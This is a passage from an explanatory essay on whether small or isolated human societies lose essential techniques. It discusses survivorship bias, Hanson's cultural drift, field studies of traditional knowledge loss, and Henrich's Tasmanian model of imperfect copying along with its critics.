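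Diamond suggests that the islanders may have died out because of inbreeding, a drought or storm, or fighting among themselves. He agrees with Rhys Jones that the cause was a lack of people, not a lack of food. They could also have forgotten something they needed, but no evidence points to that in particular. Their disappearance doesn't require an unusual explanation, because a total risk of less than half a per cent per generation, from any mixture of causes, would give an even chance of dying out over the roughly 150 generations they lasted.

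Flinders is better evidence about refounding than about forgetting. No one replaced the islanders for more than 4,000 years, although people lived throughout that time in Tasmania, only 14 miles from the island group. That gap was enough to prevent resettlement because the strait is rough, Tasmanian rafts began to sink after about ten miles even in calm seas, and the people on the nearest coast had no boats. They also thought of the islands as the home of the dead.

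Kangaroo Island, off South Australia, was also empty when Europeans arrived. Some archaeologists have thought that a stranded population survived there for several thousand years and then died out as the island became drier. Adelaide University's *Ancient sediments on Kangaroo Island show climate change drove fire activity* (2026) dates the last reliable evidence of people to at least about 5,000 years ago and notes that Indigenous oral histories describe people leaving the island after the sea cut it off. If they left, they took their knowledge with them, and the island should not count as a case of a society dying out.

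Polynesians lived for centuries on Pitcairn and Henderson, two small, remote islands in the south-east Pacific, but were gone by the time Europeans arrived. The archaeologist Marshall Weisler found that goods from the larger island of Mangareva, several hundred kilometres away, stopped reaching Henderson around 1450. The people of Henderson carried on for some time, making adzes from clam shell when they could no longer get good stone. It seems they still knew how to make tools but lacked materials, and probably marriage partners. The voyages may have ended because Mangareva ran out of large trees for canoes. It is hard to treat either island as a clear case of a society that died out because it forgot a technique.

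To show that an island lost its population because people forgot an essential technique, an excavator would need evidence that the technique disappeared while people still needed it and had the materials for it, and that the population declined afterward. Excavators have not found this sequence on any of these islands. If the people died within a generation of forgetting, the two events might be too close in time to tell which came first.

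### Survivorship bias

The lack of proven cases doesn't show that fatal forgetting is rare, though. Suppose there are 1,000 isolated islands, each with one settlement that has a 1% chance per generation of forgetting how to store food. Any settlement that forgets dies out soon afterwards, and nobody resettles the island. After 100 generations, about 366 islands still have people. An anthropologist who visits them all will find that everyone can store food and that none of these settlements has ever lost the skill. She might reasonably think that people never forget it, but about 634 settlements have, and three or four more will in the next generation.

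This is survivorship bias, since each inhabited island would have the same unbroken record if the risk of forgetting were zero. It would help her to know how many settlements there were originally. If she knew that all 1,000 islands once had people, she could rule out a risk as high as 10% per generation, because then almost certainly none of the 366 surviving settlements would be left. She could also conclude that the risk of forgetting is at most about 1% per generation. It could be lower, since some of the lost settlements may have failed for other reasons.

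This is why empty islands such as Flinders are worth studying even when we don't know what killed their inhabitants. Written history is a poor substitute because most of it comes from large, well-connected societies, which are best placed to relearn what they forget.

Another way to get around the bias is to study techniques that people can lose and survive. A society that has forgotten how to make canoes or bone needles is still there to be studied, whereas a fatal loss would have destroyed the evidence. If societies of a certain size often lose useful skills like these, they presumably run some risk of losing vital ones too. This inference is limited because people may take more care over a skill that feeds them every day, and more of them will know it.

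### Hanson's argument about modern cultures

In a 2024 talk summarised in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that selection among cultures has become dangerously weak. He claims that evolution between species does more to produce good adaptations than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures. In the last few hundred years, many small cultures have merged into a few very large ones, and the famines and wars that could make them fail have become less common. Most cultural change now happens inside these large cultures, where there is little selection for changes that benefit the culture as a whole.

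Hanson calls the result "cultural drift". He uses the term for any change in a culture's values and habits that selection among cultures no longer keeps in check, including changes that millions of people make deliberately as well as chance changes in small groups. In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, he explains that economists usually treat people as choosing what best serves their ends, whereas theorists of cultural evolution assume that people inherit most of their values and norms, which natural selection then tests. If these theorists are right, a culture cannot rely on its members to notice that an inherited norm has become harmful.

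In terms of u and s, his worry is that rapid cultural change raises u, the rate at which cultures lose traits they need, while peace and plenty lower s, the extra risk of failure for a culture that lacks them. If u exceeds s, useful traits disappear everywhere, and with only a few cultures, bad luck or a shared fashion can eliminate them sooner. The logic is sound, but it doesn't show that u exceeds s for any trait that matters, and nobody has measured either rate for modern cultures. Cultures may also fail less often because they have become better at meeting people's needs, in which case the rarity of failure is partly good news.

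Hanson applies the argument mainly to norms and values, and above all to falling fertility. He regards low birth rates as a harmful change that selection would once have removed, and he expects groups with many children, such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews, to predominate eventually. That would itself be cultural group selection, so Hanson thinks selection still works, but too slowly to spare the existing large cultures a long decline.

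Readers of Hanson's blog have disputed both the diagnosis and the forecast. One called the Amish prediction a naive extrapolation that would break down within a few decades. The objection is fair, since a small group's growth rate can change a great deal as farmland runs short or more of its children leave. Another reader pointed out that cultures have been changing very fast for centuries, while the drop in fertility in rich countries is only about two generations old. The grandparents' generation had more children as education and living standards improved. The timing makes weak selection an incomplete explanation of low fertility, but it is less of a problem for Hanson's general argument, because unchecked change can reverse direction.

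Through the copying and migration that Richerson and colleagues describe, successful practices may now spread faster than they did when groups had to fail, because people can see how other countries live and can often move there. But some group must still have the useful practice, and others must be able to tell that it causes the group's success. That is difficult with a norm whose harm takes fifty years to appear, but much easier with a technique such as growing food, because a country that could no longer do it would notice within a year.

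## What preserves a technique when no settlement fails

If a country's farmers forgot something important and the harvest failed, hungry people would look for the cause, ask anyone who still had good crops, and try other methods. Farming could survive there without any group dying out and being replaced by better farmers. On this rival view, essential techniques last because people use them every day, notice quickly when they go wrong, teach them to many others, and can borrow or reinvent what they lose.

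### How the mechanisms differ from selection

Daily use exposes mistakes. A baker who leaves out a step and gets a flat loaf knows it the same day and can try again the next. In *Bad Beliefs*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2022) argues that this works only when the result comes soon. He points out that people quickly learn to avoid nettles, but it took decades to show that tobacco harms health, partly because people could name heavy smokers who had reached old age.

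Teaching a technique to many people protects it because it is lost only if all of them die or leave without having taught anyone. Suppose that each person has a 30% chance of doing so. The chance of losing the technique is then 2.7% (0.3^3) if three people know it and about six in a million if ten do, as long as no single disaster strikes them all.

A settlement that loses a technique may recover it by borrowing or reinvention. As described earlier, a lone settlement needs a risk of about 0.05% per generation to be fairly sure of keeping a technique for 100 generations. It could forget the technique at a rate of 1% per generation and still meet that figure if it recovered from nineteen out of twenty losses before they did fatal harm. But a lone settlement has nobody to borrow from, so it would have to reinvent the technique every time.

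In the model of settlements that forget and fail, all these mechanisms lower u, the rate at which settlements lose a technique for good. Selection doesn't change u, but removes the settlements that have lost the technique. If selection is the main reason techniques last, the ones that survive should be those that lives depend on, however rarely people use them. If daily use matters more, people should keep the skills they practise often, even trivial ones, and skills they stop practising should fade within a generation or two, much faster than settlements usually replace one another.

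Borrowing also leaves different traces from replacement. A borrowed technique may appear in the neighbours' style while the borrowers' language, houses and burials stay the same, whereas much of the rest should change too if newcomers replace a people.

### What young people still learn

Field studies can test the prediction about use in communities that have not failed but are losing some of their skills. Ohmagari (1996), in *Social change and transmission of knowledge and bush skills*, studied Cree women in Moose Factory and Peawanuck, two communities in the James Bay region of northern Ontario. With help from local experts, Ohmagari listed 93 skills and pieces of knowledge that women used in the bush. Women were still passing on about half of them through hands-on practice.

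Younger women were learning to set snares and fishnets, smoke geese, tan moose and caribou hides, and do beadwork, but not some methods of preparing furs and preserving food that families no longer needed for their livelihood. They often mastered the skills that survived less fully than their elders had. Ohmagari attributed this to changes in education and values, less time in the bush, and the difficulty of learning such skills late.

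Beadwork is the most useful item on the list for telling the explanations apart. No community would starve without it, so the failure of settlements can't explain why it lasted. The decline of food preservation also fits the idea that skills depend on use. But that decline is mostly passive forgetting, and a loss rate of about half is weak evidence of how often people forget a technique they still need.

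*Reinterpreting change in traditional ecological knowledge* (Gómez-Baggethun and Reyes-García, 2013) reports that the Tsimane', who hunt, fish and farm in the Bolivian Amazon, seem to be losing knowledge of wild foods and medicinal plants but learning more about plants for building. As they move about less, they want larger houses that last longer. Paid work reduced what people knew about plants only when it took them away from their usual surroundings. Schooling had a surprisingly small effect, perhaps because the teachers were Tsimane', taught in their own language and used local examples.

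Gómez-Baggethun and Reyes-García contrast the Tsimane' with farmers in Doñana, in south-western Spain, where knowledge of traditional farming practices was about 40% lower among the young than among the old. Knowledge of traditional livestock keeping fell much less. Doñana's farmers went on farming, but from the 1960s they took up new crops, machinery, fertilisers and pesticides, and a new national park kept them off some of the land where they had used the old methods.

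Comparing what old and young people know can mislead, because people also learn as they age. *Ethnobotanical study of wild edible plants among Oromo communities in Aseko District*, a survey in Ethiopia, found that people over 50 named a median of five wild food plants and those under 35 only two. It presents the gap as a sign of decline, but the younger people may not have finished learning. *Long term secular change of ethnobotanical knowledge* tried to separate the effects of age and birth date among 556 Tsimane' adults born between 1920 and 1985. Gómez-Baggethun and Reyes-García report that it found no evidence of a long-term loss. Later surveys that followed the same people over time did suggest a fall in the number of plant uses they reported.

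Most of these studies also test what people can say, which may differ from what they can do. *An empirical comparison of knowledge and skill* tested 43 Tsimane' on how to make an arrow or a bag, then assessed their skill at making one, and found no association between the two scores. With so few people, the test could have missed a modest link, but the result is still a good reason not to treat a list of plant names as a measure of whether a community can feed itself.

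A recent gold rush in Papua New Guinea shows how fast daily practice can change. The Awiakay, about 500 people in the lowland forest, lived mainly on sago, a starch from palm trunks, along with game, fish and wild plants. *Traditional ecological knowledge and local language amid a gold rush* (Hoenigman and Si, 2026) describes how most families moved to gold camps after 2020 and began living on rice and tinned fish. By 2023 most had abandoned their gardens. Women became reluctant to pound sago in the forest because of the danger of rape, and people from neighbouring villages now sell sago in the camps.

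Hoenigman and Si showed 61 Awiakay speakers photographs of 80 plants and animals. Men correctly named 51.4% of them in Awiakay and women 37.9%, and the lowest-scoring children tended to come from the families most involved in gold panning. Hoenigman and Si acknowledge that it is too early to say the gold rush caused this, and the adults presumably still know how to make sago. But if the camps last for another generation, the Awiakay could lose the technique while their neighbours keep it. They would then depend on those neighbours to supply sago or teach them how to make it.

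### Learning beside people at work

Children in a gold camp miss out on practical skills as well as formal lessons, because people learn many of those skills alongside others who are already working. *Household food practices and implications for food security and child feeding* reports that women in Timor-Leste said they had learned to cook by watching and helping their mothers and other older women. A household that cooks every day trains its next cooks without setting aside time to teach them.

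In *Teaching and the acquisition of complex and opaque cultural skills and knowledge*, Bira, Hewlett and Hagen (2026) followed 59 children in two societies in southern Ethiopia for two hours each. Teaching was associated with "opaque" knowledge, such as that of medicinal plants and social norms, where a learner cannot see how an action serves its purpose. It was not associated with skills that were merely complicated, such as making bows or producing honey. The researchers classed farming among the activities that children could learn by watching. The result is partly circular, because they considered whether a skill needed instruction when they classified it. Still, it suggests that people can keep up much essential work with little deliberate teaching, as long as children are there to see it.

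People who live near each other don't all learn from one another. Jang and Redhead (2025), in *Transmission networks of long-term and short-term knowledge in a foraging society*, asked all 132 people in a BaYaka village in the Republic of the Congo with whom they shared foraging skills and news of where to find food. After correcting for reporting errors, they estimated 408 links for skills and 689 for food locations. People passed on skills mainly within families and from older to younger, while they shared news more widely and in both directions.

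BaYaka adults also kept learning from their elders, so someone who missed a skill in childhood could pick it up later. This makes a common skill less likely to be lost. A skill that only one or two families know is less secure, because the rest of the village may never learn it.

### Stranded explorers

If nobody nearby knows a technique, people have to work it out again. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that they usually can't. As evidence, they offer what they call the "lost European explorer experiment", in which explorers stranded where local people live well try desperately to survive, but die or suffer terribly because they lack local knowledge.

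Their main example is Sir John Franklin's expedition, which left Britain in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. When food ran short, the men set out on foot, and all of them died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. In *Culture*, Boyd asks why 129 men could not find enough food in a region where Inuit had raised children for at least 700 years. The Netsilik, the Inuit of that area, call the island's main harbour Uqsuqtuuq, which means "lots of fat".

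Boyd and colleagues describe how hunters got seal fat in winter. A hunter had to find a seal's breathing hole under the snow, smell whether a seal still used it, and feel out its shape with a curved piece of antler. He laid a bit of down over the opening and stood motionless in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. Then he struck with a harpoon whose detachable head held the seal on a line. To stand still that long, he needed clothing made from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur was the right thickness. The seal fat fuelled the lamps that melted ice for drinking water.

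Levy points out that the separate parts of such a package are often of little use alone. For example, a good harpoon is little help to a hunter who freezes while waiting for a seal to surface. Trial and error therefore gives a beginner few partial successes to build on. It works much better for someone who already has a working tool. Boyd and colleagues note that a small random change to a mediocre bow has roughly an even chance of improving it, while a large change seldom helps.

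In West Greenland, kayaks veered off course before hunters could aim their guns. In 1824 a hunter named Jens Reimer fixed a wooden plate to his stern to imitate a ship's rudder. It was noisy and its fastenings tended to fail. Younger men copied it but were embarrassed by their crude versions, so they hid them below the waterline, where they turned out to work. Hunters spent the next fifty years improving the design. These men could invent a keel because they already had good kayaks. By the same reasoning, a society that still has a poor version of a technique has a fair chance of restoring it, while one that has lost every version has a much harder task.

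The Burke and Wills expedition across Australia failed because its members missed one step in preparing nardoo, a plant the local Yandruwandha people made into cakes. Levy recounts that the explorers, short of food, accepted some of these cakes. They then refused further help, apparently because they disliked depending on people they thought inferior, and made the cakes themselves by grinding the seeds, mixing the powder with water and baking it. They did not know that the Yandruwandha roasted the seeds before grinding them, which removed toxins, and their own cakes did not nourish them. The one survivor accepted more help from the Yandruwandha, and the others might also have lived if they had been willing to ask for it.

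Neither expedition is a fair test of what a settled society could reinvent. Boyd and colleagues say Franklin's men had two years to learn, but the men carried three years' food, so they had little need to hunt at first and were probably weak by the time they needed to. They also had far more people to feed than a typical Netsilik group. Above all, the explorers were newcomers who had to work out a whole way of life at once, whereas a society that forgets one technique still has the others. The choice of cases matters too, because expeditions that coped on their own make less memorable stories, and Boyd and colleagues don't say how many there were.

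These objections weaken the evidence from explorers, but they don't show that a society can reinvent a lost technique when it needs to. The Inughuit of north-west Greenland knew the Arctic, had most of the skills they needed and remembered what kayaks were, but for about forty years they could not make one, until visitors showed them how. Learning from people who already have a technique can be much quicker. Boyd and colleagues contrast Franklin with the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen, who spent two winters on King William Island from 1903. The Netsilik taught him to sew clothes from skins, catch seals and drive dog teams, and his expedition was the first to get through the Northwest Passage.

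### Skills that daily use does not protect

Cooking a staple food has most of these protections. People do it daily, a failed meal is obvious, nearly every household has someone who can teach it, and the neighbours probably cook something similar. Planting and harvesting are nearly as well protected where most families farm, although a mistake takes months to show.

Knowledge that people seldom use is much less secure, even when it could save their lives. *Wild edible plants traditionally collected and used in southern Yemen* compared surveys from 1988–1992 and 2014–2016. The plants that few people had mentioned in the first survey were the ones that young people in the second barely remembered or did not know. In a Mòcheno-speaking community in the Italian Alps, the number of kinds of wild herb that people knew or used fell from 23 in the early 1980s to eight in 2025, according to *When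 minority language persistence is not enough*. The eight included yarrow, wormwood and nettle, which people still put in teas and home remedies.

The losses in southern Tunisia are more worrying. *Ethnobotanical Study on Plant Used by Semi-Nomad Descendants' Community in Ouled Dabbeb* found that people no longer knew the uses of more than 38 local plants that their nomadic and semi-nomadic forebears had used widely. Plants eaten when food was short were prominent among them. Selection among settlements would favour communities that remembered such plants, but only when a famine came, and by then a community that had forgotten them might have nobody left who could teach their uses.

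Not every community shows this pattern. *Traditional knowledge hiding in plain sight* found no link between age and plant knowledge among the Chácobo of Bolivia. *Global trends of local ecological knowledge and future implications*, a review of many such studies, found that losses were common but uneven across kinds of knowledge. What people lose depends heavily on what replaces it. In Doñana, pumped groundwater reduced the need to grow mixed crops or choose drought-tolerant plants. The pumps both relieved and hid the effects of drought, so farmers had fewer chances to notice that they were losing the older methods.

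Daily use also gives little protection against mistakes whose harm appears only after months or years, since people can repeat them every day without learning that anything is wrong. It cannot protect a craft that only a few people know, like the canoe-building Rivers described, however often everyone else uses what those few make.

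## Loss through imperfect copying in small populations: Tasmania

A technique can decline while many people still practise it, if each generation learns it slightly less well than the last. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that this had happened in Tasmania, where rising seas had cut a few thousand people off from everyone else. His paper started a long dispute about whether small populations lose difficult skills simply because they are small.

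### What Tasmanians stopped making

People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, across land that the sea flooded between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. The flooding isolated the Tasmanians until Europeans arrived. According to Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, their whole toolkit at that point consisted of about 24 items. Men hunted and fought with one-piece spears, stones and throwing clubs. Aboriginal people across the strait on the mainland had nearly all of the Tasmanian tools and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes.

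A short list of tools isn't enough to show a loss, because the Tasmanians may never have had some of the missing tools, such as boomerangs. Bone tools are the clearest case of loss. People in Tasmania were making them at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, excavators found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers about 7,000 years old, but only one for every fifteen in layers about 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappear from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago, and no European observer mentioned one.

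The evidence that Tasmanians lost warmer clothing is less direct, because it rests on sensible inferences from tools and climate. In historic times Tasmanians slung wallaby skins over their shoulders, tied them with scraps of skin, and spread grease or ochre on exposed skin. Their neighbours across the strait wore snug possum-skin cloaks. Wear on old Tasmanian bone tools suggests that people used some of them to make warm clothes, so the clothes and the tools may have been lost together. Henrich also reasons that the islanders' ancestors could hardly have survived the last ice age without something warmer than a loose skin.

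The end of fishing is the most striking loss, if it happened. Between 8,000 and 5,000 years ago, fish seem to have supplied about a fifth of the meat that Tasmanians ate, second only to seals. Fish bones then became rarer, and by 3,800 years ago they had disappeared from sites all over the island. Early European visitors caught many fish and offered them to Tasmanians, who refused them in disgust. But Everett Bassett has argued that Tasmanians may never have fished, because the bones match the sizes and kinds of fish that seals eat and could have come from the guts of butchered seals. Henrich replies that the later layers still contain seal bones but no fish bones. That is a good reply, but it leaves open whether people forgot how to fish or decided that fish were not worth catching.

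Not everything declined. Over the same period, people began making smaller and finer stone tools, from material they fetched from further away.

None of these changes destroyed Tasmanian society. Diamond estimates that about 5,000 people lived on the island when Europeans first reached it in 1642, some 3,000 years after the last bone tools. British colonists began settling there in 1803, and within about thirty years violence, disease and forced removal had killed or exiled most of the Aboriginal population. Tasmanian Aboriginal people live on the island today, although writers long called Truganini, a woman who died in 1876, the last of them. Melbourne University Publishing's *Into the Heart of Tasmania* puts that description in quotation marks.

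Many people object, with reason, to describing this history as "regression". The low opinion of Tasmanians is much older than the archaeology. In 1819 the colonial writer W. C. Wentworth called them "still more barbarous and uncivilised" than mainlanders and ignorant of fishing. Rhys Jones quoted the passage in a lecture for AIATSIS (1978), Australia's institute for Indigenous studies. Jones himself wrote of a "slow strangulation of the mind". Henrich rejects that idea. His model assumes that people everywhere learn equally well but differ in how many others they can learn from.

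### How copying can wear a skill away

Henrich explained the idea with an archery school in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006). A grandmaster who scores 150 on a test trains 1,000 novices, most of whom end up scoring between 20 and 40. The best student becomes the next grandmaster. On Henrich's assumptions, the best of the 1,000 should score about 180, so the next class will have a better teacher. The best of only ten students would score about 88, and the next class would learn from someone much worse than the original master.

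More generally, suppose that N people learn a skill in each generation and all copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most fall short of that person's skill, most commonly by α, and results vary around this by an amount that depends on β. Henrich models the variation with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. In the archery school, α is 120 and β is 20.

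Whether the average skill rises depends on how far the best performer is ahead of everyone else and how much people lose in copying that performer. With a Gumbel distribution, the best of N people is ahead of the average by about β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The average copy falls short of the best performer by α − 0.577β, which is a little less than α because a few very good copies pull the average up. The change in average skill from one generation to the next, Δz, is the lead minus the shortfall:

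Δz = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill holds steady when Δz is zero. Solving for N gives the smallest number of learners, N*, that can sustain the skill:

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

The ratio α/β measures how hard the skill is to copy. It also determines the chance that any one learner will surpass the master, which for difficult skills is close to exp(−α/β). The table shows what follows for four levels of difficulty:

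| Difficulty (α/β) | Chance that a learner surpasses the master | Learners needed (N*) | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 in 400 | 227 | +2.9β | +1.3β |
| 7 | 1 in 1,100 | 616 | +1.9β | +0.3β |
| 8 | 1 in 3,000 | 1,670 | +0.9β | −0.7β |
| 9 | 1 in 8,100 | 4,550 | −0.1β | −1.7β |

If α/β is 8, a population with 4,000 learners gets better at the skill while one with 800 gets worse. If α/β is 7, both get better, though the smaller one more slowly. Henrich can therefore explain why Tasmanians refined their stone tools while giving up bone ones.

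Henrich's figure of 800 learners is a rough estimate for Tasmania. He started with Jones's estimate of 4,000 inhabitants, then left out children, half the adults (because men and women did different work) and older people unlikely to learn anything new. His figure of 4,000 learners before the flood is only an illustration, since nobody knows how many people exchanged skills across the old land bridge.

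The model can explain the loss of only some skills. A drop from 4,000 learners to 800 lowers Δz by 1.6β for every skill, so only skills with α/β between about 7.3 and 8.9 switch from improving to declining. Easier skills keep improving, and harder ones were already declining. The range is wider if the earlier pool of learners was larger. But nobody has measured α or β for any Tasmanian tool, so there is no independent reason to think that the lost skills fell within the range.

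### Why need does not protect a skill

The formula has no term for how badly people need a skill. If keeping a baby warm and decorating a basket are equally hard to copy, a population too small to maintain one skill is also too small to maintain the other. People presumably practise and teach a skill more carefully when their lives depend on it, which would lower α, but not necessarily by enough to preserve the skill.

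If a skill provides food, its decline could speed itself up, because worse hunters bring in less food, fewer people survive, and the next generation has fewer good hunters to copy. *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion*, a recent modelling study, builds on a similar feedback between population and culture. This feedback can produce two stable outcomes, a large population with advanced techniques and a small one without them.

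Imperfect copying also weakens the protection of having many settlements, if they all learn from one another. Tasmanian bands seem to have been in regular contact. Once people had dogs, hunting with them spread quickly across the island, and stone from a quarry near the west coast turned up in sites along the western and northern coasts. If the bands all learned from one another, a skill too hard for their combined population to maintain would decline in all of them together, leaving no neighbour to teach it or to resettle the land.

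Bands would have been no safer in isolation. A band of forty or fifty people has only about ten learners for a skill that one sex practises. Henrich's formula implies that ten learners can sustain a skill only if α/β is below about 2.9. Contact between bands let them keep much harder skills, but it also meant that they lost skills together.

Reinvention gives little protection in this model, because people learning the rediscovered method would again copy it imperfectly. Henrich uses this to argue that cultural drift does not explain the Tasmanian losses. If bone tools had vanished by chance, he says, someone should have reinvented them in the following three thousand years, and they should have spread again. The argument is fair if the tools were hard to copy and people still had a use for them, but his critics doubt both.

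### Does the Tasmanian record fit?

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, note that bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the broken end on something rough. After bone points disappeared, Tasmanians still wove baskets, built waterproof shelters and bark canoes, mined ochre, strung necklaces of pierced shells, and learned a large repertoire of songs and dances. Most of these look harder than sharpening a bone, so it is difficult to see how a population too small to keep making bone points could have maintained these other skills.

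This objection seriously weakens Tasmania as an example. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), Henrich, Boyd and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper, but they wrote that a tool has to be considered together with everything people used it for. An awl may have been easy to make but have gone out of use when people could no longer sew a fitted cloak. In that case, the difficult skill that declined was sewing the cloak, and the evidence that Tasmanians ever made such cloaks is much weaker than the evidence for the awls.

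Other critics think Tasmanians had good reasons for what they did. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006) that their tools were sufficient for their tasks. On his account, people weigh the time it takes to learn a skill, and skills usually disappear when people change how they get their food or find another tool for the job. Ron Vanderwal had suggested earlier that grease and ochre kept out the cold and wet better than clothing.

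Henrich answers by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. The Ona and Yahgan lived about ten degrees nearer the pole than the Tasmanians, in a similar windy maritime climate, and also ate seals, birds and shellfish. Like the Tasmanians, they used grease, but they wore it with sewn capes, leggings and moccasins. They had bows, nets, bird snares and four kinds of barbed spear. Making a bone-tipped arrow took them fourteen steps and seven different tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians, and they stayed in touch with peoples further north.

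The comparison shows that people can live on a cold coast without giving up bone tools and fitted clothes. It does not show that Tasmanians would have lived better with a Fuegian toolkit, and their survival for thousands of years without one supports Read's argument.

Henrich also tried to allow for climate statistically. He scored foraging peoples by the number of parts in their most complex food-getting tools, then calculated the score expected from each people's climate. Tasmania's expected score was about 27 and its actual score was 7. The Tiwi, who lived on islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland, had an expected score of about 15 and an actual score of 6. The people of Groote Eylandt, who had the same climate as the Tiwi but a shorter crossing to the mainland, scored about as expected.

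The Andaman Islanders are hard for Henrich to explain because they scored well above the prediction, although Radcliffe-Brown had reported that they could not make fire. Henrich suggests that they learned from visitors from Asia, and cites a few mentions of the islands by Chinese, Japanese and Arab writers, but admits that this is little evidence. Contact may explain the results for each of these islands, but testing a theory that attributes simple toolkits to isolation and complex ones to contact requires a measure of contact that doesn't rely on the toolkits.

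Henrich's best point against Read is that a young hunter on an island where nobody makes boomerangs can't tell whether learning to make one would be worth the trouble. If people had tried bone-working and decided against it, later sites should contain many half-finished tools, but they do not. Read replied in *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model* that he did not dispute the mathematics, but that the model rests on an assumption that is invalid for real toolkits and that data from hunter-gatherers contradict its predictions.

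### Whom learners copy

The model's most questionable assumption is that everyone copies the best performer. If children copy only their own parents, the best performer's skill passes only to that person's children, and a larger population doesn't give anyone else better teachers. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (Vaesen 2012) tested alternatives to Henrich's assumptions. In its simulations and later ones by Vaesen and his colleagues, skill was not linked to population size when learners copied their parents or did what most people did. When learners copied people at random, the two were linked only within a certain range of population sizes.

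The same research suggests that other details matter less. Henrich's main result still held when Vaesen replaced the Gumbel distribution with a normal distribution. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) found that population mattered much less if complexity was defined by how much the parts of a thing depend on one another. But according to Henrich and colleagues, even that model reproduced the original result when learners copied the best performer.

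Henrich had in fact allowed for learning from parents. If a share p of learning is from the best performer and the rest is from parents, his formula becomes:

Δz = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

Skill then changes more slowly, but N* stays the same as long as p is above zero. However, if p is zero, skill never changes under the formula, which implies that children copy their parents without any loss. If children also fell short of their parents, as they presumably would with a difficult skill, a population would need more than N* learners to keep its skills.

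How people in small societies learn is therefore important. Vaesen and colleagues cite several studies in which people learned mainly from their parents. Henrich and colleagues argue that people usually start with their parents and later copy someone who does noticeably better. Fijian villagers do this most with skills in which people differ widely. The Aka of central Africa told researchers that they had learned most things from a parent, but Aka boys learned elephant hunting from great hunters. Interviews may thus record a person's first teacher and miss the later ones. The BaYaka kept learning from their elders as adults, which also fits Henrich and colleagues' account fairly well.

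The evidence makes it likely that people copy successful performers at least some of the time, but it does not show that they do so as consistently as Henrich's simplest formula assumes. Henrich calls this assumption conservative because learners who are worse at finding the best performer would lose skills more easily. He is right, but this supports only the claim that skills can decline. It does not support the claim that larger populations keep skills better, because a larger population does little to help learners who hardly ever find the best performer.

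A society can also get worse at a technique without giving it up. Vaesen and colleagues imagine a group that catches 100 fish a day with nets until an epidemic kills some of its best fishers and the catch falls to 90. The group would not have to abandon nets, because it could practise more, eat more of other foods or accept having fewer fish. Henrich and colleagues reply that many tools fail completely when one part goes wrong. A society that forgets how to make bowstrings cannot use its bows, and soon has no reason to make arrows. Their reply applies to a bow but not to a net with slightly uneven knots, so it matters which kind of failure is more common.

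No one has good figures for how hard real skills are to copy. Read and Andersson (2020), in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution*, argue that the model works only if it assumes implausibly high levels of skill. They note that a group of 500 has about ten people in the top 2% of ability. By Henrich's formula, 500 learners can sustain any skill with α/β below about 6.8. If a skill is harder than that, ten people in the top 2% are not enough, because learners need a far more exceptional person to copy. The disagreement is largely about whether skills with α/β of 7 or 8 are common.

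Adrian Bell observed women in Tonga learning an old and difficult weaving technique, and used their results to estimate α and β. Henrich and colleagues report that the women's skills followed a Gumbel distribution, and that a decline was quite plausible if the teachers were not skilled enough. Tongans had lost this technique after European contact, and weavers began to reconstruct it from a tattered piece in a museum. A surviving object can therefore help people recover a skill when no teacher is left, which Henrich's formula does not allow for.

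### Comparing toolkits

If the model is right, larger populations should have more complex tools. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested this in 2010 by counting the tools that ten Oceanic societies used to gather food from the sea. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tool and more complex ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Islands suit this test because the sea limits contact, but ten is a small sample. Read (2012) argued that the Oceanic data do not support the model.

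A larger study, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), also found the predicted link. It compared 40 farming and herding groups, and the larger groups had more tools and more complex tools. Mark Collard later joined Vaesen in criticising the theory.

Their 2016 review counted eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause. Only two found the predicted link, one in Oceania and the other among small-scale food producers. In four of the rest, tool complexity was linked only to environmental risk, roughly how likely people's food sources are to fail. People may make more elaborate tools where a failed hunt could mean starvation. Vaesen and colleagues add that neither positive study accounted for specialists. Large societies can support full-time smiths and carpenters, who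 become skilled through practice, so large populations could have better tools even if Henrich's explanation were wrong.

Henrich and colleagues object that this tally is misleading, because several of the negative studies used much the same data and one did not test anything. They also say the studies measured the wrong population, because N is the number of people who learn from one another, which can be far larger than a local group. The data for western North America listed nine Shoshone groups as separate populations, although Shoshone groups intermarried and held rituals together. Baskets, bows and obsidian spread widely across the region, and several Californian peoples used the same shell money.

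The head counts were also unreliable, with errors large enough that they could easily hide a real effect. Henrich and colleagues checked the main source's figures for fifteen Californian groups against independent estimates, and only one matched. The North Foothill Yokuts had 360 people in one source and 3,900 in the other.

This is a strong objection to the negative studies, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a census does not measure N, positive results based on a census are also doubtful, except perhaps on islands where outsiders rarely landed. Until someone can measure how many people a learner could have learned from, supporters can explain away a failed prediction by saying that the group had contact with more people than the census counted.

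### Experiments with group size

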